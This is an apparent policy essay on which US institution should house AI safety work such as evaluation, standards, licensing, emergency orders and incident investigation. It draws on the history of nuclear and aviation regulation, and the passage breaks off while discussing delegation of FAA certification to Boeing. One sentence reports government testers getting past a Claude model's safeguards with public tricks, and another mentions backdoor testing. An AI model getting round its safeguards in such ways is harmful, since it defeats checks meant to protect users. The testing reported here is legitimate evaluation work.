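# Where to house a government AI safety mission: existing laboratories, a standards body or a new agency

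## What a government AI safety mission does and where it can be placed

A government AI safety mission is a state's work to find out what advanced AI models can do and to act on the findings, whether by publishing them, writing standards or stopping a release. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several US bills set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Since late 2023, a number of governments have set up offices for part of this work. The US office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has officially been CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British office is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until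 February 2025.

Nobody in the United States has settled which institution should do the work, and a new Congress takes up the question in January 2027. CAISI is small, with funding of about $15 million a year according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. That consists of a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. One bill now before Congress would keep CAISI where it is, another would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department, and a third would give the testing to the Department of Energy. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will lapse, so sponsors will have to choose an institution again. In a November letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" for regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that a bill would also have to survive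 a presidential veto.

### The six tasks

"AI oversight" sounds like one job. It is at least six, and they call for different staff and different law.

Research means working out how to measure or reduce a danger when nobody yet knows how. For example, IFP considers testing for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) an open research problem.

Evaluation means running structured tests on a particular model to see what it can do or how it behaves. In November 2024, the US institute published its tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which its researchers got past the model's safeguards with publicly available tricks (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). Testers prefer pre-release access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it. The work is laborious. According to IFP, evaluators have to try different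 software set-ups around a model to draw out its best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, stumbled on the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, take research to design and are then used to evaluate new models. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

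Standard-setting means writing voluntary guidance on good practice for companies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, drafted guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse.

A government can make safety requirements compulsory through binding rules and licences. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for large developers' safety plans, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. The official would also license private evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, and the very largest developers would have to hire one. Letting a private evaluator, or the company itself, do part of a regulator's checking is called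 delegation.

An emergency order stops or restricts a model at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). The government soon allowed Anthropic to redeploy the models, and users were to regain access from July 1, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

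Incident investigation establishes what went wrong, for example how a thief copied a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). It is different from incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control to the Commerce official, but the bill's summary doesn't mention anyone responsible for finding the cause.

The earliest institutes took on only the tasks that need no legal authority. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, and their core functions were research, standards and cooperation. Cooperation with companies and other governments is part of all six tasks, so it makes little sense to look for a separate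 host for it. The European Union took a different approach at about the same time, with an AI Office that both evaluates models and regulates the market.

### The possible hosts

A national laboratory is one of the 17 research laboratories of the US Department of Energy. Contractors, often universities or consortia of companies, run nearly all of them and choose their directors with the department's approval. The department provides most of the funding from its congressional appropriation, and other agencies can pay for additional work. Most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a wider class of organizations. A contractor runs each FFRDC for one government sponsor and accepts limits on outside work. An FFRDC has no power to compel anyone, so it can examine a company's model only if the company agrees or if an official with legal power obtains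 the model and passes it on.

A standards body, such as NIST in the United States, develops measurements and voluntary technical standards but does not enforce them. The president nominates NIST's director, the Senate confirms the nominee, and Congress funds the agency through the Commerce budget. CAISI has operated inside NIST without a statute of its own, and the Commerce Department names its head. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that when the last head resigned after three months, the department put NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to its findings.

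The two main candidates among the security agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The president appoints the heads of both with the Senate's consent. Congress funds both, the NSA through a largely classified budget. Each can give binding security instructions to parts of the government, but neither has a general power to make an AI company hand over a model. A security mission doesn't by itself give an agency access to models. According to IFP, CISA still couldn't use Claude Mythos, a model alarmingly good at cyberattacks, weeks after Anthropic released it. Even so, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 assigns tasks to the heads of both agencies and the Treasury Secretary,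 according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

An office in a department works under a cabinet secretary and is funded from the department's budget. Depending on the statute, the president or the secretary appoints its head. The office can compel whatever Congress has authorized the department to compel, though a statute can split authority among several officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules. The Secretary would keep the power to suspend a model, and the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who opts in, would pursue civil penalties for breaches of the reporting and audit duties.

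A new executive agency would sit outside the cabinet departments. The president would appoint a single head with the Senate's consent and could dismiss that person at will. The agency would have its own line in the federal budget and only the powers Congress gave it. Existing executive agencies have very different powers. The Environmental Protection Agency can penalise a polluting factory, while NASA runs a space programme and regulates no industry.

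The last option is an independent commission, a regulator run by several members with fixed terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered five-year terms. Congress appropriates its budget, and the commission recovers most of that money in fees from the companies it oversees. It can write rules, refuse a licence, impose fines and order a reactor to shut down. Congress wrote the laws governing such commissions so that the president could not remove a member merely for an unwelcome decision.

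### Place and power are separate choices

Where a body sits in government and whom its head answers to are separate from what it can make a company do. A body becomes a regulator when the law lets it set binding rules and enforce them with penalties, licences or orders. Congress can give these powers to a body almost anywhere in government.

A government AI safety mission can have powers that its location would not suggest. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which is best known to AI researchers for its laboratories. The programme could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, but Chemical Facility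 Security News' *Review* (2025) calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme". That seems right, because a company that must keep the department satisfied before every release is in practice regulated by it.

Congress could also create a free-standing agency, with a director and a budget, and limit it to publishing advice. UK AISI is some evidence that an advisory body can still have influence. It has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer finds it more influential across its government than CAISI is in Washington. But UK AISI also has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, so the comparison can't separate the effect of where it is housed from the effect of its resources.

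Some lawmakers already treat where an AI safety office sits and what powers it has as separate questions. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI into law, and the House Science Committee advanced it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it should have more authority and funding. The FRONTIER Act raises the opposite worry. It grants generous powers, but a post on the forum LessWrong complains in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and the bill's official summary mentions neither staff nor a budget for the new under secretary.

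The choices do affect each other, though. Developers now show CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might be less open with a tester that can fine them, although it is hard to say how much less. A legal duty to hand over models would make access depend less on goodwill, but testers also learn a good deal from informal conversations with a developer's engineers, which a statute can't easily require.

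### Criteria for judging a host

Six considerations recur in arguments about where to house the mission. The first is technical skill, which means having people who can design, run and interpret tests of frontier models, the same people AI companies want to hire. The second is access to secrets, both the companies' (unreleased models, weights and internal records) and the state's. Testing whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowing what a weapon-maker would find helpful, and much of that is classified, so IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with partners like the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The third is legal power to demand information, forbid a release or punish a breach.

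A safety mission needs independence from both AI companies and politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the developers or by vendors they select. A host may also have conflicting mandates to promote an industry and to keep it safe. The House Science Committee (2026) quotes NIST's mission as, in part, "to promote U.S. innovation". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could be true, so independence is the one criterion on this list that a sensible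 official might not want to maximise.

Speed of start-up is the time from decision to useful work. The Senate bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to establish its programme, and the FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, but these deadlines show only the intended speed. Durability is the ability to outlast a change of president or a budget cut. It has support on both sides of politics. Brookings asked for a permanent statutory testing body in 2025, and *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, recommends that Congress authorise CAISI to guard its mission "against political turnover". Speed and durability can conflict, since a president can create an office by order in weeks and a successor can abolish it just as fast.

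The tasks differ in how much they ask of a host under each heading.

| Task | Technical skill | Access to models and secrets | Legal power | Independence | Speed of start-up | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Very high | Useful; much work can use public models | None | Moderate; other scientists can check results | Moderate | High; projects run for years |
| Evaluation | Very high, all year round | Unreleased models; classified facts for weapons tests | None while developers cooperate | High; bad results cost companies money | High; new models keep coming | High; testers need to compare models over time |
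| Standard-setting | High | Some knowledge of company practice | None | High, above all from any single company | Moderate | High; companies plan around standards |
| Binding rules and licences | High, partly on loan from evaluators | Company records and test results | Full | Very high | Low; rulemaking is slow anyway | Very high |
| Emergency orders | Enough to understand a warning | Test results and intelligence within hours or days | Full, with review by a court | High, but someone must answer to the public | Very high | Moderate; the power matters more than the office |
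| Incident investigation | High, especially in forensics | Logs, weights and witnesses | Power to demand evidence | Very high, including from the regulator | High; the team must exist before the incident | High; lessons build up over many cases |

A laboratory could begin the research next month without a new statute. An emergency order needs a clear legal basis and an official who will be accountable for it. It is hard to think of one host that suits both, which is the main argument for dividing the mission. The drawback is that one body then has to pass its findings to another, and this went poorly in June 2026. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department acted. The results had little apparent influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers.

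## Separating promotion from safety: the record of nuclear regulation

A government that wants its AI industry to grow must decide early whether the officials who promote it may also judge whether its products are safe. In the United States, one agency did both jobs for nuclear power from 1954 until 1974, when Congress split the agency to separate them.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when nuclear technology was mostly used for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build reactors. In addition to its weapons work, the agency now had to encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes these two functions as inseparable in many ways but incompatible within a single agency. Walker and Wellock wrote as official historians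 of the AEC's successor, which has some interest in that conclusion, but the record supports it fairly well.

Combining the duties made sense at the time because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or one of its contractors. In 1956 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, considered a separate safety body and advised against it. Their main concern was that a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. People planning an AI regulator now have the same concern.

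The committee had asked for that study because a group of utilities wanted to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it didn't have enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners still voted three to one to grant a construction permit, on condition that the company settle the open questions before it started the plant. Weeks before the vote, the AEC's chairman had told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the expert panel in law, making its reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor application, but it left the AEC in charge of both promoting nuclear power and regulating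 its safety. The reactor was built, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

### The emergency core cooling dispute

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel will start to melt. Engineers had assumed that if this system failed, the containment building around the reactor would still keep the radioactivity in. In October 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen, a safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that a molten core might break through the containment because reactors had become so large. From then on, public safety depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything like full scale.

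The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project was repeatedly delayed, partly for lack of money. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, was responsible both for developing new reactors and for all reactor safety research. He cared most about the fast breeder. The fullest account of what followed is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. They plainly side with the AEC's critics, though they quote at length from sworn testimony. They cite reporting in *Science* that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or about 8.5 percent, of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research.

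In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated mock core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that real emergency systems would fail. But the results cast doubt on the computer programs that predicted how those systems would behave, and the AEC was relying on those programs to license reactors.

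The results came at a bad time for the AEC. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and the agency was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. According to Walker and Wellock, it tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued "interim acceptance criteria" that every plant's emergency cooling had to meet. Walker and Wellock think the criteria would have forced some plants to run cooler, and so at lower power, but Primack and von Hippel say that every reactor then running or being considered for a licence could meet them.

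That same month the AEC stopped paying for an experiment at Oak Ridge. Researchers there had found that fuel rods swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature the new criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the flow of water. William Cottrell, the laboratory's director of nuclear safety research, wrote to the AEC that he was "astounded" by the decision.

The public learned of all this through the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT whose members had little background in reactor engineering. When three of them visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised to find that the scientists there largely shared their doubts. To stop the issue from holding up one plant after another, the AEC held a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and took 135 days. Among the witnesses were people from every part of the AEC's own system:

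- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who analysed reactor systems at AEC headquarters, had objected in writing to the whole approach before the AEC adopted it. As the hearing began, Rosen's superiors moved him to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer.
- Philip Rittenhouse, whose fuel rod experiment the AEC had cancelled, testified that many colleagues shared his concerns. Asked to back this up, he read out 28 names.
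- Curtis Haire managed the safety programme of the contractor in Idaho. He testified that his laboratory's reports went to Shaw's office before publication, and that his staff had had to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw, asked whether this was censorship, answered "yes" in the questioner's sense of the word and defended it as a way of keeping out speculation. Haire's employer later gave him a different job, and denied that this was a reprisal.

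The AEC's leaders sent conflicting messages. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, asked the director of Oak Ridge, Alvin Weinberg, to make sure that his staff testified fully and without reservation. Weinberg did so, and complained in reply that the AEC should have involved the laboratories in writing the criteria. But when Shaw wanted someone off his programme, Weinberg could save that person's job only by moving them to a part of the laboratory that Shaw didn't fund.

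The laboratories had the knowledge, but the head of reactor development controlled their money, their publications and, in practice, some of their staffing. Primack and von Hippel add that his office impeded contact between the safety researchers and the AEC staff who licensed reactors. The licensing staff therefore could not count on hearing what their own commission's best experts thought.

In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its local licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with 17 new plants. In May 1973 another new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took conventional safety research away from Shaw's office, and Shaw resigned within weeks. The final cooling rule, issued in December 1973, tightened the interim criteria slightly.

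Later experiments supported the AEC's engineering judgement. The Idaho test reactor began running with nuclear fuel in 1978, and its emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 regulators allowed companies to use more realistic, less cautious calculation methods. The AEC's confidence in the hardware was therefore roughly right, but it had no good grounds in 1971, because the AEC's own development division had underfunded or cancelled the experiments that might have provided them.

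### What Congress divided in 1974

Critics had argued for years that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the industry it promoted. The oil embargo of 1973 gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to want the two roles separated as well. Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, he hoped, do it faster. Speed, the subject of later complaints, was one of the original arguments for separation.

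The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC. It moved licensing and related regulatory functions to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and everything else, including the weapons programme, reactor development and the laboratories, to an Energy Research and Development Administration. The NRC opened in January 1975. The research administration became part of the Department of Energy, which dates from October 1977 according to the NRC. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore put AI testing under a department descended from the part of the AEC that kept the promotional work.

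Congress also had to make sure that a regulator without laboratories could still do research. The Act gave the NRC its own research office, which decides what the agency needs to know for licensing. Other federal agencies must provide the research services it requests, in their own facilities or through contractors, and the NRC reimburses them. They must also give it information and physical access to their facilities. In practice, the NRC pays the Department of Energy, and a laboratory such as Oak Ridge or Idaho does the work and reports to the NRC. A development chief in Shaw's position could no longer cancel an experiment merely because he disliked its results, since the NRC funds it.

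This arrangement falls short of full independence. A laboratory that receives some NRC funding still gets most of its income from the Energy Department, which also funds new reactor designs, and a scientist there might reasonably wonder which agency matters more to their career. Later amendments to the Act partly address this by forbidding the NRC, the Energy Department and many of their contractors to punish employees who report violations or testify about them. The NRC must also employ enough experts of its own to know which questions to ask and to judge the answers.

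An AI regulator could copy most of this quite cheaply. It would need a research budget that the promotional side can't control, a legal claim on the laboratories' time, and the right to publish the research it pays for.

### Three Mile Island

The new regulator had its first severe test on March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity got out.

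The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, harshly criticized the NRC. It noted that Congress had meant to separate the agency from promotion, then quoted a serving commissioner who thought it "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The panel found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. The NRC would label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants. It could then license each plant without solving the problem, and some of these problems stayed open for years.

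Another finding had little to do with promotion. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut off emergency cooling during an incident with a faulty valve. The NRC's published account didn't mention the operators' mistake. An NRC inspector raised it inside the agency in 1978. After about five months without results, he went directly to two commissioners. They took him seriously, but he met them only a week before the Three Mile Island accident. An agency responsible only for safety can lose a warning like this as easily as one that also promotes the industry.

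The panel also pointed out that the NRC did not do its full safety review until a plant was nearly ready to run. By then the owner had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials were reluctant to order major changes. A regulator can face that kind of pressure even if it has no duty to promote the industry. A tester who first sees an AI model a few days before its launch is in much the same position, because the developer has already paid for training and fixed the launch date.

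The split still made a difference. The NRC was only four years old and had inherited staff and habits from the AEC, but after the accident it behaved very differently from the AEC in 1971. It stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and set up an office to study incidents across all plants. Shaw's division would probably not have agreed to the licensing pause. The President's Commission, chaired by Kemeny, wanted to go further and replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress kept the five and strengthened the chairman's powers.

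### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and safety together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the utility TEPCO, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, whose members included a former prosecutor, a seismologist and a physician. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the inquiry held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that relations between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it oversaw. The inquiry accused both the regulators and TEPCO's management of having "deliberately postponed decisions" on safety measures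 they had several chances to take, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Its main conclusion, given in beSpacific's *Report*, attributed the accident to organisational and regulatory systems rather than to the competence of particular people.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the industry ministry. The new body wrote stricter rules and made every reactor pass a new review, and the first restart under those rules came in August 2015. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, and NISA had never taken a comparable step.

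Japan's reform is probably the best single case for separation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the regulator. Japan changed the rules and the leadership at the same time, after a disaster that would have made almost any regulator stricter. Industry can also capture a regulator that has no mandate to promote it, because a company usually knows more about its plant than the inspector does and may later hire the inspector.

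### Offshore drilling, and what Carrigan found

The US government drew the same lesson from the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, which released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected revenue from them and regulated their safety. According to The Regulatory Review, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar called these "three distinct and conflicting missions". He began to break up the agency within a month of the explosion, and by late 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

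In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, challenges the common view that conflicting missions within agencies explain the Gulf spill, Fukushima and the 2008 financial crisis. One problem with that view is that it starts from the disasters. Many agencies combine regulation with other work and never make the news, so a list of failures can't show whether the combination caused them.

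Carrigan's research therefore compared a broad set of US federal agencies, and added a formal model and a detailed study of the Minerals Management Service. He found that, as the conventional view holds, regulators with substantial non-regulatory duties perform worse on average. But he also found that keeping the functions together can sometimes still work better than dividing them between two agencies. This is plausible where one task supplies information that the other needs.

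The average calls for some caution, because Congress doesn't hand out mandates at random and agencies with several jobs may have harder ones. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* offers a more usable test: having several priorities does the most damage when one of them conflicts with the targets of a particular programme. The AEC fits this well, because it was trying to get reactors built and every serious safety doubt threatened to delay one.

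For AI, the test supports a narrower separation than the slogan "separate promotion from safety" implies. One body can do research, evaluation and standard-setting, because a finding that a model is dangerous is useful to all three. The same finding would count against a body with a target for the adoption or export of American models. NIST's stated mission of promoting innovation lies somewhere between these cases. Better measurement helps an industry grow without anyone having to hide a bad result, but the mission could become a problem if the Commerce Department began to judge CAISI by American companies' sales.

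### Did a safety-only regulator choke nuclear power?

The main objection to separation is that it makes the regulator too cautious. People blame a regulator with only a safety mission when something goes wrong but give it no credit for electricity, so it has a strong incentive to keep asking for more studies. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, makes a version of this argument in *TMI Lessons*. He dismisses the reorganisations that followed Three Mile Island as moving boxes on a chart, which did nothing to align the NRC's goals with society's need for cheap, clean power at a tolerable level of risk. An AI company could make the same argument against an agency that is held responsible for catastrophes but not for delays to new medicines.

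The record of American nuclear regulation looks bad at first. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire got its construction permit in 1977 and its full-power licence in 1990. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Utilities placed no new reactor orders for decades after 1978.

The causes are harder to sort out. Licensing was already slowing under the AEC. Walker and Wellock put the average time for a construction permit at about one year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Over those years the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, and utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation. At Seabrook and Shoreham the longest fights were over emergency evacuation plans. Massachusetts and New York refused to take part, and the NRC changed its rules so that it could license Seabrook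 without Massachusetts's cooperation. New orders stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, so the tougher rules that followed it can't explain why utilities stopped buying. Electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive.

The NRC may still share the blame for high costs. It rewrote requirements after 1979 while dozens of plants were under construction, and changing a half-built reactor costs far more than changing its design before construction starts. The most recent large project, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, is ambiguous evidence. The owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, under a newer system that combines the construction and operating licences. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.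 Four years of licensing is slow, but most of the delay came during construction, when the main contractor went bankrupt. Critics reply that the NRC's demands slow construction too. Regulation probably explains a real part of the cost of American nuclear power, but nobody has shown convincingly that it explains most of it.

Congress has accepted some of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law of July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The *Energy Reorganization Act* now directs the NRC's head of reactor regulation to support "efficient, timely, and predictable reviews". These changes seem sensible because they keep safety as the agency's job and add a duty to avoid needless delay.

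President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025 made a bigger change. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and told it to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that objected to the Lake Erie reactor in 1956, to the minimum the law allows. Three weeks later the president dismissed one of the commissioners. The order also called for a complete rewrite of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due in November 2026. Even on that schedule, no reactor can yet have operated under the new rules, so it is too early to measure their effect on cost or safety.

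The order ties the rewrite to a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. By Carrigan's test, this is the risky kind of second mandate, because refusing a licence now makes the president's target harder to reach. A companion order went further by having the Department of Energy, which funds much of the country's reactor development, approve some privately built test reactors without an NRC licence.

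## Dividing certification, investigation and incident reporting: the record of aviation

A government that keeps promotion apart from safety must still decide whether one agency should do all the safety work. American civil aviation divides that work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft and writes the rules, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why aircraft crash, and the space agency NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, most of which harmed nobody.

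### What the FAA and the NTSB do

The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation. A manufacturer with a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on certification plans, which list the safety rules the design must meet and the test or analysis that will prove it meets each one. Once the manufacturer has proved that the design meets the rules, the FAA issues a type certificate for it. The FAA then approves the factory's production system, and every aircraft built there needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can order repairs to aircraft already in service, ground a whole model or fine an airline. It also runs air traffic control.

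The NTSB is an independent agency with a five-member board. Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events in other kinds of transport, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). After a crash, its investigators take charge of the wreckage and the recorders, and they can subpoena documents and witnesses. They ask the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to lend engineers, who know the aircraft best, but the board alone determines the probable cause. By law, nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

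The board can't order anyone to act on its findings. It makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it but may reject them.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA employed the controllers on duty and had laid out the helicopter route, so an FAA inquiry would have had to examine the agency's own work. The NTSB's final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including that the FAA require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. In February 2026 the NTSB was still telling House leaders that their draft bill left out this requirement. According to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026), Congress agreed in November to require the equipment on civilian aircraft but had not settled the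 rules for military ones. An investigator with the power to give orders could have moved faster, but it would have had to judge its own orders when investigating the next crash.

### Why the investigator left the Transportation Department

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and put it inside the Transportation Department, alongside the FAA. In 1972 a cargo door burst open on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended a better door lock and vents in the cabin floor. The FAA issued no order and let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and 346 people died.

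The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress declared that the board had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency because it might criticize those agencies or their officials. The Act protected the board's freedom to tell the public when a regulator ignores its recommendations. Independence wouldn't have fixed the DC-10, since the board had already made the right recommendation and the FAA had not enforced it.

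### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing 92 people. The pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). United warned its own pilots and the FAA knew about it, but there was no established way to warn TWA.

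In spring 1975 the FAA launched a confidential reporting programme and promised not to punish people who used it, but hardly anyone did. Aero Crew News' *NASA’s ASRS* compares using the programme to confessing a crime to the police. That August the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, which had researchers who wanted data on human error and had no power to punish anybody. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, with NASA as the "honest broker", a term used in the NASA paper *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*.

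A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, and they remove the names before adding the account to a public database. The FAA pays for the system and waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and there was no crime or accident. Linda Connell, who ran the system for NASA, told the pilots' association AOPA that it helped to name NASA as the recipient rather than an unspecified third party. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. People choose whether to report, so the totals are a poor measure of how often things go wrong, but they suggest that pilots trust the arrangement.

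The FAA had promised leniency under both programmes, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the people who designed the NASA system also pushed for stronger immunity.

### The FAA's duty to promote aviation

Under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the FAA also had a duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and critics blamed the dual mandate for weak oversight of the airline. That October, Congress removed the promotional wording and made safety the agency's highest priority.

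The change was smaller than it sounds. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not mean to alter the FAA's organisation or functions, and that their main concern was how the public might perceive them. Under the statute, the FAA's head must still "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The worst certification failure in the agency's history came two decades after this reform, and it had more to do with who did the checking than with any duty to promote aviation.

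### How Boeing came to check the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it delegates. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to act on its behalf. Under a 2005 rule, a company could instead run an in-house unit and choose the unit's members itself. Boeing had such a unit from 2009. It grew to about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

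There is a serious case for delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The company's engineers also know the design better than a visiting official can.

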